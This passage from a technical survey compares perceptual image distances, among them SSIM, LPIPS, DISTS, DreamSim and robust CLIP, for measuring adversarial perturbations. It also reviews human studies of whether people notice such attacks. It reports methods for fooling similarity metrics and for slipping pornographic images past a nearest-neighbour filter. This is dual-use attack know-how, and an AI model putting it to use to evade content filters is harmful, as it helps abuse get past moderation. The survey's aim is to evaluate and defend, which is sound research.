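$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_a m_b}{C_1 + m_a^2 + m_b^2} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\,s_{ab}}{C_2 + s_a^2 + s_b^2} .$$

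Here $m$ is a patch's mean pixel value, $s^2$ is its variance, and $s_{ab}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are bright and dark in the same places. The constants prevent division by a number close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. Identical patches score 1, and lower scores mean less similarity.

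Suppose a grey patch has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker may change each pixel by eight levels. The attacker could add eight to every pixel, or toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether to add or subtract eight. The calculations below for each option ignore small chance variations in the noise.

| Quantity | Add 8 everywhere | Add or subtract 8 at random |
|---|---|---|
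| L∞ distance | 8 | 8 |
| L2 distance for $n$ pixels | $8\sqrt{n}$ | $8\sqrt{n}$ |
| New mean | 136 | 128 |
| New variance | 100 | 100 + 64 = 164 |
| Covariance with the original | 100 | 100 |
| First factor | 34,822.5 / 34,886.5 = 0.998 | 1 |
| Second factor | 1 | 258.5 / 322.5 = 0.80 |
| SSIM | 0.998 | 0.80 |

Both norms are the same for the two changes, but SSIM falls negligibly for the first and substantially for the second. In both cases, the numerator of the SSIM fraction is less than the denominator by 64, the square of the pixel change. SSIM measures this difference relative to the patch's squared brightness if the whole patch shifts, and relative to its variance if the pixels move independently. Brightness is large here and variance is small, so the noise lowers SSIM about a hundred times as much as the shift does.

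The same noise lowers SSIM less on a busier patch. SSIM would be 0.988 on a patch with a standard deviation of 50, as in gravel or foliage, and 0.48 on a perfectly flat patch. This matches human perception, since grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in a hedge, whereas a pixel norm is the same in both cases.

For a whole picture, software usually computes SSIM in many small patches and averages the results. Hameed and György used SSIM to find adversarial pictures that an attack had wrecked. In one case, two altered versions of a handwritten 3 had L2 distances of 2.69 and 2.67 from the original and almost the same L∞ distance. The first was nearly destroyed and had an SSIM of 0.39, while the second was easy for a person to read and had an SSIM of 0.58. Their attack had produced the second picture by limiting the loss of SSIM, so the example favours SSIM. It also shows that a readable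 picture may have an SSIM well below 1.

SSIM still compares patches in fixed positions, so it penalises small shifts and rotations. It also has trouble with colour.

### Colour distances

For colour pictures, software computes SSIM separately on the red, green and blue channels and takes the average. The average doesn't reflect whether the channels changed in the same direction. On the patch above, raising all three channels by eight levels makes the grey slightly lighter. Raising red and blue by eight and lowering green by eight turns the patch mauve. Both changes have the same L∞ and L2 distance, and SSIM is about 0.998 for each.

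Colour scientists designed the CIELAB system so that equal distances would look roughly equally different. It describes a colour by its lightness $L^*$, its position between green and red $a^*$, and its position between blue and yellow $b^*$. The basic colour difference is the Euclidean distance between two such descriptions:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2} .$$

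After conversion from standard screen colours, the lighter grey differs from the original uniform mid-grey by about 3.1 and the mauve by about 11.3, so the tint is more than three times as large a change by this measure. A later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects for regions of the colour space where equal distances do not look equal.

Hameed and György report that Zhao and colleagues (2020) used a perceptual colour distance to make adversarial examples. An attacker using such a distance can make large numerical changes to colours where people are less sensitive to them. But the distance describes how different two patches of plain colour look side by side. When it is applied pixel by pixel to photographs, it doesn't account for patterns that have moved, so shifting a sharp edge by one pixel still counts as a large change.

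### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares two images using the features a trained neural network computes from them. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They had noticed that features from networks trained to classify photographs were useful for training image generators, and asked how well these features matched human perception. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which uses LPIPS to detect generated images, describes the procedure for VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

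1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations, the outputs of its internal units, at five layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, and at each position there is a list of numbers, one per channel. Roughly, each channel responds to a particular pattern.
2. Scale the list at each position to length 1.
3. Subtract one picture's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight.
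4. Square the results, add them up over the channels, and average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add the averages from the five layers.

The formula, in the form that the German organisation appliedAI gives, is

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw}) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of a layer's grid, $\hat y$ and $\hat y_0$ are the scaled lists for the two pictures, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel.

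In a made-up layer with one position and two channels, the original picture might give activations of 3 and 4, which scale to 0.6 and 0.8, and the altered picture 4 and 3, which scale to 0.8 and 0.6. Each channel then differs by 0.2, so with weights of 1 and 0.5 the layer adds $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.05$ to the distance. An altered picture with activations of 6 and 8 would add nothing, because scaling cancels a change that strengthens all the channels by the same factor.

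*Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps. LPIPS compares patterns instead of pixels, and its weights reflect how much each channel matters to people.

The weights come from a forced-choice test. Zhang and colleagues collected the BAPPS dataset by showing people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asking which copy looked more like the original. The distortions include traditional distortions such as blur and noise, typical neural network errors, and the output of real software for tasks such as sharpening and colourising.

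Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, report how well several distances agree with these choices on the 36,344 validation examples. Five people had voted on each example. LPIPS based on AlexNet, an older classifier, scored 69.8%, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM.

LPIPS scored below 70% partly because people disagreed with one another. If four people chose one copy and the fifth chose the other, no distance can match more than 80% of the votes. The voters were unanimous on only 12,227 examples, about a third, so no distance could score above 87% overall. On the unanimous examples, LPIPS matched the voters' choice 92.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% for SSIM and 79.7% for L2.

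These results support LPIPS, but SSIM's advantage over L2 in the grey-patch example almost vanishes across a wide mix of distortions. The results don't establish how well LPIPS measures visibility, because participants compared two distorted copies and nobody asked them whether they could see a distortion. A distance could rank distorted images very well and still be unreliable near the point where distortion first becomes noticeable, which is where attackers try to stay.

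### Successors to LPIPS

Several later metrics also compare features, but in different ways. DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) compares summary measures of each feature map rather than comparing the maps position by position, so two photographs of the same lawn can be close even if no blade of grass matches. On the BAPPS examples on which people were unanimous, DISTS agreed with them 91.3% of the time, slightly less than LPIPS with AlexNet. ST-LPIPS, developed by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network's design so that slight misalignments affect the distance less.

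Other researchers have tried to build metrics without human judgements. The perceptual information metric (PIM) learns from consecutive video frames, which usually show nearly the same scene. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) presents a metric that uses neither a neural network nor any prior training. It derives a description of each image by solving a weighted least-squares problem when the images are compared. This metric can't inherit vulnerabilities from trained features, but an attacker could still target its formula.

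DreamSim compares whole scenes rather than small patches. It combines features from three large vision networks, two of them versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. Its designers fine-tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset of human choices between high-resolution synthetic images that differ in ways such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test set, the best result in their comparison. On BAPPS it scored 73.1%, about two points below the best of their own metrics, which they built from more robust versions of CLIP. They averaged over the six parts of BAPPS, so their BAPPS figures are not comparable with Ghildyal and Liu's.

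The best metric therefore depends on which human judgement it needs to predict. DreamSim is the strongest at predicting how similar two scenes look overall, which is closer to label preservation than to visibility. A high score on NIGHTS is weak evidence that a metric can predict whether people will notice faint noise, because the images in NIGHTS differ in ways that anyone can see.

### Fooling the distance itself

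A metric that contains a neural network is vulnerable to adversarial changes, as neural networks are. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on the BAPPS examples where all five people had agreed on which of two copies was more similar to the original. They slightly altered the more similar copy to increase its measured distance from the original, until the metric rated the other copy as closer. In one test they used projected gradient descent, limiting changes to about four brightness levels out of 256. In another they changed a single pixel, using only the metric's output.

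| Distance | Agreement with unanimous voters | Correct choices reversed by gradient attack | Correct choices reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

DISTS stands out in the table because it combines high agreement with good resistance to the gradient attack, although the single-pixel attack succeeds against it about as often as against LPIPS with VGG. The pixel changes were tiny. For LPIPS with AlexNet, successful gradient attacks moved the pixel values by a root mean square of 1.3 levels. Ghildyal and Liu judged the changes imperceptible from such error figures and by looking at the images themselves. They did not repeat the vote with new participants, but changes this small are unlikely to have reversed a unanimous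 vote.

The attack also works against metrics the attacker has never seen. Ghildyal and Liu moved pixels slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, and kept 2,726 altered pictures that looked unchanged. They then added 20 steps of gradient descent against the same metric and tested the resulting pictures on other metrics. This reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with VGG, 39% of those made by one version of PIM, 33% for DISTS and 12% for L2. ST-LPIPS with AlexNet was almost as robust as L2, with 13% reversed, and agreed with people much more often.

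Kettunen and colleagues (2019) had already attacked LPIPS in *E-LPIPS* and proposed a remedy. Their metric applies the same random transformation $T$ to both pictures, computes LPIPS, and averages over many transformations:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\, d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y)) \,\big] .$$

Each transformation offsets the pictures by up to seven pixels, may mirror them or swap their axes, shuffles the colour channels, dims each channel by a random amount, and shrinks the pictures about one time in three. This should make a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions much less effective. Kettunen and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew about the defence and followed gradients through the random transformations. In Ghildyal and Liu's later test, the averaging did not protect E-LPIPS from moved pixels, which reversed 21% of its correct choices even before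 any gradient steps, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG.

This can cause trouble even when an attack doesn't target the metric. appliedAI attacked a VGG16 classifier and measured the perturbed photographs with LPIPS. As a control, it added perturbations made for some photographs to other photographs, where they rarely fooled the classifier. If LPIPS measured only what people see, the two groups should have received similar scores. When LPIPS used VGG16, the adversarial pictures scored clearly higher than the controls. When it used AlexNet, the gap nearly disappeared for projected gradient descent, but not for Wasserstein attacks, which shift brightness between pixels. appliedAI concluded that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing different kinds of attack and that surveys of people are still necessary. At a minimum, researchers who report LPIPS should base it on a different network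 from the one they attacked, and name that network.

In all of these experiments, a barely visible change produces a large distance, which makes an attack look cruder than it is. The opposite error, a small distance for an obvious change, is more dangerous if the distance is used as a budget, because an attacker searching for the most damaging picture within an LPIPS limit has an incentive to look for such changes. The reversal figures don't measure how many of them exist.

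### Metrics that resist attack

One reply is to build a metric with a provable bound. LipSim does this by training a network to imitate DreamSim under a constraint: if the input changes by some L2 length, the features may move by no more than that length. Write $f$ for such a network and $d(r,x) = \|f(r)-f(x)\|_2$ for the distance between a reference $r$ and another image $x$. Then for any perturbation $\delta$ of the reference,

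$$|\,d(r+\delta,x) - d(r,x)\,| \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

When the metric chooses between two images, the attacker can increase one distance by at most $\|\delta\|_2$ and reduce the other by at most the same amount. The choice is therefore safe if the original gap between the distances was more than $2\|\delta\|_2$. Plain L2 has the same guarantee, but Ghildyal and Liu still reversed a quarter of its correct choices because many of the gaps were small.

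A bound of this kind limits only how fast the distance can grow. A function that returned zero for every pair of images would satisfy it, so a distance's robustness is meaningful only if the distance also agrees with human judgments.

The other reply is adversarial training. R-LPIPS applies it to LPIPS directly, using the human choices in BAPPS. Croce and colleagues started from CLIP, which already turns images into useful features. They define similarity as the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, $\text{sim}(x_1,x_2)$, and distance as $\sqrt{1-\text{sim}(x_1,x_2)}$. One of their two training methods, FARE, needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from those of the original network $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ on the clean image, and then trains the new network $\phi$ to reduce that movement:

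$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big] .$$

The other method, TeCoA, attacks and trains CLIP as a classifier, using ImageNet's labels. Both used a budget of 4/255.

Croce and colleagues then compared the metrics on the two sets of human choices. They attacked the reference picture for 100 steps, with changes limited to 4/255. The figures show the percentage of human choices that each metric matched.

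| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA) | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP (TeCoA), fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

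Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but in Croce and colleagues' experiments it raised CLIP's agreement with human similarity judgements, even though the training used none. The gain appeared for every CLIP design they tried and on both datasets. They hypothesise that adversarial training suppresses fragile features, which carry little meaning for people, and leaves those related to shape and content.

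The results on BAPPS are much less encouraging. Under attack, the best robust CLIP metric in the table scores well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because the attacker knows the right answer and pushes the metric away from it. For LipSim, the table shows accuracy under actual attacks. Its provably guaranteed accuracy at a given attack size cannot be higher than its accuracy under attacks of that size.

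Croce and colleagues also tested the metrics in a filter for pornographic images, which people have a motive to attack. The filter compares each upload with 1,500 labelled pictures and copies the label of the nearest one. They altered pornographic pictures by up to 8/255 to make them resemble harmless ones. The filter still labelled 75.0% of them correctly when it used robust CLIP trained with FARE, compared with 5.4% with DreamSim and 26.2% with LipSim. Fine-tuning the robust model on the NIGHTS choices, which brought it closer to human judgments of one kind of similarity, raised the figure to 78.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pornographic pictures from 92.2% to 85.0%.

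### What an LPIPS value means

An LPIPS value has no natural unit, so it helps to compare it with the values that familiar operations produce. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used the standard budget of 8/255 to attack models that answer questions about photographs. They measured the altered pictures with SSIM and AlexNet-based LPIPS. For reference, they also measured a high-quality JPEG copy and a picture cropped by two pixels and stretched back to its original size.

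| Change | Mean LPIPS (lower is more similar) | Mean SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG copy at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack within 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

On LPIPS, the attacked image is about eleven times as far from the original as the JPEG copy and slightly nearer than the crop. On SSIM, it is much nearer than the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but not strictly imperceptible, since it is visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures. The LPIPS distance also varies widely around its average, reaching 0.385 for the most altered picture.

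The attack is easier to see than a two-pixel crop. The crop gets a fairly high LPIPS and a low SSIM because it moves every edge slightly, but it leaves clean surfaces clean, so someone without the original has almost nothing to notice. Adversarial noise leaves the edges in place and adds texture, which can be visible in a plain sky even without a comparison. The comparison with JPEG is more informative because neither change moves the picture's contents. It suggests that the standard budget allows considerably more change than a careful re-save makes. The attack was not aimed at AlexNet, so appliedAI's objection is weaker here, though it still applies.

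### Matching the distance to the threat

The L∞ norm has practical advantages that no perceptual metric shares. A program can enforce it by clipping each value, it contains no trained network that an attacker could fool, and most published results on robustness use it. It is still a sensible choice for comparing two training methods under identical conditions, as long as nobody presents the budget as a limit on what people see. L2 also has a simple formula and is guaranteed to respond to small changes. It suits cases where the total amount of change matters more than the largest one.

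An artist who wants to cloak a painting needs a distance that reflects what viewers notice. Of the widely used metrics, LPIPS has the best evidence on small-scale distortions, and researchers can compare their values with many published ones. SSIM is a useful second measure because anyone can trace a low score to a particular patch and to a change in brightness or pattern. If the cloak may alter colours, a colour distance will detect a tint that barely affects SSIM. DISTS suits surfaces such as grass or fabric, where viewers care about the texture and not the position of each blade or thread.

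L∞ and SSIM both exaggerate the change when a pirate streamer crops the picture, whereas ST-LPIPS was designed to tolerate small misalignments. For larger changes that keep the content, DreamSim comes closest to human judgement, as long as nobody is attacking the comparison. A copyright filter has to assume that somebody will, which favours robust CLIP, whose features held up far better in the pornography test. If the operator needs a proof of robustness, LipSim is the candidate, although it agrees less with people.

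Replacing the Lp norm with any of these metrics does not help with the phishing page, which has no original to measure from.

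## Testing whether people notice the change

The distance between two pictures can only predict whether people will notice the change. To find out, researchers have to show people altered and unaltered pictures and ask them, and the results depend heavily on how they ask.

### The question and the viewing conditions

Researchers must ask participants whether a picture has been altered, not what it shows or which of two copies looks closer to the original. Participants also need to know what counts as an alteration. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) sets out a full procedure for such studies and provides software to run them. Its instructions to participants list filters, recolouring, dead pixels and unnaturally sharp edges as modifications. They also warn that the real photographs date from the early 2000s and that indoor lighting can turn a picture yellow. Without this warning, people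 might mistake poor photography for tampering.

The threat model determines whether participants should see one picture or two. An artist can compare a cloaked painting with the original, so a side-by-side test is suitable. Someone watching an AI agent's screen sees only the altered picture, so participants should see single pictures too. The side-by-side test is normally harder for an attacker to pass, because both pictures have the same content and any difference must come from the alteration. A person who sees only one picture has to guess whether a grainy sky comes from an attack or a cheap camera.

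Viewing time should also match the threat. Participants in Fazlija and colleagues' studies could take as long as they liked and spent six to eight seconds on each picture on average, which is longer than a driver has when passing a road sign.

Viewing distance affects how coarse the attacker's noise looks. On a screen with four pixels to the millimetre, a picture 224 pixels wide measures 56 mm and, from 60 cm away, spans about 5.3 degrees of the visual field, or 42 pixels per degree. From 30 cm there are only about 21 pixels per degree, so noise that varies from one pixel to the next looks twice as coarse and is easier to see. Researchers in a laboratory can fix the distance and calibrate the screen. Fazlija and colleagues work online, where they can require a desktop or laptop computer and ask people to turn the brightness up, but cannot control the screen's resolution or how close people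 sit.

### Separating what people see from what they suspect

The hit rate is the share of altered pictures that people call altered. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that they also call altered. Someone who answers "altered" every time has a hit rate of 100% even if they can't tell the two kinds of picture apart.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in vision science, combines the two rates. It assumes that every picture gives the viewer some impression of tampering, which varies from picture to picture along a bell curve. Altered pictures have a curve of the same width but a higher average. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. A suspicious viewer has a low threshold, which raises hits and false alarms together. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in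 standard deviations, and it does not depend on the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. The table holds the hit rate at 80% and varies the false-alarm rate, using illustrative values, not results.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
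| 80% | 30% | 0.842 − (−0.524) | 1.37 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.842 − 0 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.842 − 0.842 | 0 |

Any of the three rows could be reported as "people detected 80% of attacks". To interpret the d′ values, suppose an unbiased viewer sees one altered and one unaltered picture and must pick the altered one. The theory gives the chance of a correct choice as $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard bell curve below $x$. That chance is 83% for a d′ of 1.37 and 72% for a d′ of 0.84. A just-noticeable difference, set at 75% correct, corresponds to a d′ of 0.95, so the first change is above the threshold and the second is below it.

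A low hit rate can also mislead, because people may still be able to tell attacked images from clean ones. In a 2026 study, people flagged 42% of attacked images at ε = 16 (in brightness levels out of 255) and 27.4% at ε = 8, the standard budget. If they had flagged 5% of clean images, d′ at ε = 8 would be 1.04, which is better discrimination than an 80% hit rate with 50% false alarms. If they had flagged 27.4% of clean images, d′ would be zero.

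The threshold still matters to a defender, because a guard who could see a change but rarely reports one is of little use. But a threshold measured in a study doesn't carry over to the real setting, because people who expect half the pictures to be fake, as in many experiments, will be more suspicious than people scrolling through a social network.

### Recruiting and checking participants

Fazlija and colleagues designed their procedure for unrestricted attacks, which change an image without any Lp-norm limit on the size of the change in pixel space. Recolouring an object is a typical example. They recruit participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies, and proceed as follows.

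1. Prolific invites only people who have said that they speak fluent English and are not colour-blind. The researchers don't advertise these requirements, since some people would misdescribe themselves to qualify.
2. Participants look at five images of coloured dots. Four hide a digit and one contains none. A single mistake ends the session, because someone who can't distinguish the colours would make a recolouring attack look better than it is.
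3. Participants see six pairs of pictures and must pick the modified picture in at least five. The researchers edited these pictures by hand so that nobody practises on the attack under test.
4. Participants rate 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are unaltered photographs and fifty are successful attacks, both drawn at random.
5. The other six pictures check attention. Three are grossly corrupted, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers exclude anyone who fails two or more.

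These checks remove many people. Of the 128 people invited for the first attack, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the practice pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Many of those who failed the colour test had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

Strict screening could bias the result towards sharp-eyed viewers. For one attack, the researchers also checked the result with people who had got only four practice pairs right. This added seven people to the original 61 and moved the average rating of altered pictures only from −1.67 to −1.65. The sample also had limits that screening can't fix, since the median participant was 29 and South Africans were overrepresented.

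How many people a study needs depends on whether it is meant to judge an attack or individual pictures. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) planned in *How Real Is Real?* to collect at least ten ratings for each of 6,000 pictures per attack. This required 600 people, and they meant to invite 690 to allow for poor answers. Participants would have used a slider from −100 to +100. The final procedure uses the five-point scale and recommends 50 people, at a cost of about £215 per attack. Fifty people produce 2,500 ratings of altered pictures, which is plenty for an average but may mean only one or two ratings for a particular picture.

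### Testing for equivalence

To show that an attack is invisible, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which can show that any difference between the ratings of altered and unaltered pictures is too small to matter. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a study with five inattentive participants would probably find none either.

The researcher first chooses a margin. Fazlija and colleagues use 0.2 rating points. The test then tries to reject two claims about the gap $\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}$ between the average ratings:

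$$\text{gap} < -0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gap} > 0.2 .$$

The researcher can call the two sets of pictures equivalent only if the data reject both the hypothesis that the gap is −0.2 or lower and the hypothesis that it is 0.2 or higher. At the usual 5% significance level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

Suppose the estimated gap is 0.05. With a standard error of 0.06, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, and the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.30, and the attack fails because the true gap could plausibly be 0.25. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

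A smaller margin requires many more people. Suppose the gap has a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 between individuals. To have a 90% chance of passing, a study would need about 44 people for a margin of 0.2 and about 174 for a margin of 0.1. This calculation leaves out variation between pictures, which raises both numbers. Fazlija and colleagues account for both kinds of variation by fitting a statistical model with separate terms for people and pictures before running the test.

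Their margin comes from the data on the first three attacks. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants per attack and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. For one attack, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 either side of the middle. The margin therefore reflects measurement noise, and nobody has shown that a difference starts to matter to viewers at 0.2 points. The simulation may also understate the noise, because any two groups of 50 drawn from a pool of 61 people share at least 39 members.

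The 0.2-point margin is strict. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3 across the six main studies, so the margin is about 0.16 standard deviations. If we treat this as a d′, a viewer choosing between an altered and an unaltered picture would be right about 55% of the time. An attack could therefore fail the equivalence test even if its changes were well below the just-noticeable difference.

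### Six attacks that did not pass as unaltered

Fazlija and colleagues applied the procedure to six unrestricted attacks, with 346 participants in total. Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. cAdv feeds false colour hints to a network that colours photographs. Natural Color Fool recolours each region with colours that regions of the same kind have in a large photo collection.

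The other three attacks use diffusion models, image generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack and ACA alter the generator's compressed description of a picture, then turn it back into pixels. AdvPP generates new versions of the picture that should fool the classifier and keep the original's meaning.

The target was an ImageNet classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The researchers discarded photographs with watermarks, filters or several possible labels, and started from 2,966 that the classifier labelled correctly. In the table, a success is a picture that fooled the classifier, and the last column gives the share of altered pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated as modified.

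| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

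All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The study's size doesn't explain the failures, because even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin of 0.2, and the p-value for the hypothesis that the gap exceeds that margin was 1.000 for all six. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack with another 50 people. A slightly different version of this attack had won a 2021 competition, and it works without access to the target classifier. It fooled the classifier with only 108 pictures and still had a gap of 1.01.

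They conclude that people can easily tell attacked pictures from real ones. This seems right for Natural Color Fool, which often spreads strong, unrealistic colours across the whole picture, but it is too strong for AdvPP. By the same rough conversion as before, AdvPP's gap corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, so a viewer would pick the altered picture from a pair about 74% of the time. That is close to one just-noticeable difference, and the participants' task was to look for alterations, with the chance to compete for a place on a leaderboard.

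The classifier's robustness also makes it harder to compare these results with earlier claims, because an attacker has to change a picture more to fool a robust model. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the recoloured pictures looked more altered than the examples in the original papers. This may be because the earlier researchers attacked weaker models, or because they chose flattering examples.

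Participants trusted real photographs less in the studies of AdvPP and ACA because the altered pictures were harder to spot. Real photographs had average ratings of 0.59 and 0.72 in those studies, compared with 0.92 or more in the other four. Participants also took longer, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The rating of real photographs can shift by 0.44 points between studies, more than twice the margin, so an attack's rating is meaningful only when compared with the same participants' ratings of real photographs.

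The attacks that fooled the classifier most often were not the ones people found hardest to notice. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the largest gap, and AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the smallest gap. A paper that reports only how often an attack fools the model therefore doesn't show how visible the attack is to people.

### Software as a first screen

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could replace the participants. It rated every picture on the same five-point scale, from nearly the same instructions, and judged 95.8% of the real photographs to be real. Checking 2,966 pictures costs about $4.90. They recommend GPT-4o as a preliminary screen because it consistently flagged the pictures from four of the six attacks. It did worse on ACA and missed most of the AdvPP pictures.

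Part of the problem is the threshold. GPT-4o flagged only 29.5% of the AdvPP pictures, but it failed to recognise at most 4.2% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of at least 1.2. Comparing its average ratings, 0.50 for AdvPP pictures and 1.81 for real photographs, would show a researcher that AdvPP leaves traces, which counting only negative ratings would mostly miss. Either way, the screen is better at rejecting an attack than at approving one, so an attack that passes it still needs to be tested on people.

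Similarity metrics did worse. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them, including SSIM and LPIPS, with the average human rating of each altered picture. The best overall was TOPIQ, a learned quality metric. Its rank correlation with the human ratings (1 would mean identical ordering) reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv but was rarely above 0.3. Some of this weakness may be due to the human data, because Natural Color Fool pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average. But the metrics did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people found hardest to see, where no metric had a correlation above 0.10 even though each picture had about ten ratings.

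Measures that compare whole collections of pictures were misleading too. Natural Color Fool scored as the most realistic of the six attacks on the best known of these measures, the Fréchet distance.

### Faint noise on birds and faces

The SCOOTER studies provide little evidence about the standard budget of 8/255, since none of the six attacks is limited to it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested that budget directly in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, which also introduces a new training method. They surveyed 330 people recruited through Prolific.

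Participants first saw two example pairs, each with an unaltered bird photograph next to an attacked one. The attack was 8/255 in the first pair and 1/255 in the second, to show how faint a change could be. Participants then judged whether each of 50 photographs, shown one at a time, had been perturbed. The photographs showed ten birds, each in its original version and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants flagged more than 80% of the pictures at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but almost always missed the faintest changes.

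Two features of the survey may have raised the hit rate. Four out of five pictures were altered, so anyone who noticed this had reason to answer "perturbed" more often. Each bird also appeared five times, so people could compare a noisy version with a clean one they remembered, which makes the test more like a side-by-side comparison.

The false-alarm rate was probably low, however. People rarely flagged pictures changed by one brightness level, and they presumably didn't flag untouched pictures much more often. Redgrave and Czajka plot how often people flagged the original photographs but don't calculate d′. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, an 80% hit rate would mean a d′ of about 1.7, clearly above the just-noticeable difference. The survey is therefore good evidence that alert viewers can see an attack at 8/255 on photographs of this kind.

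Xu and colleagues, who designed cloaks to protect photographs of faces, ran a much smaller study. They showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of photographs at each of three budgets, with each original beside its cloaked version. The volunteers said whether the first picture was perturbed, the second was, or both were the same.

| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

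Xu and colleagues conclude that the cloak is indistinguishable at 4/255, because volunteers answered correctly 35% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing among three answers. This reasoning is doubtful because it assumes that volunteers who saw no difference guessed evenly. Their honest answer would have been "both are the same", which was apparently never correct, since the paper describes no identical pairs. If they always chose that answer, the 35% would mean that volunteers spotted the cloak in about a third of the pairs. If they guessed evenly, it would mean that almost nobody saw anything.

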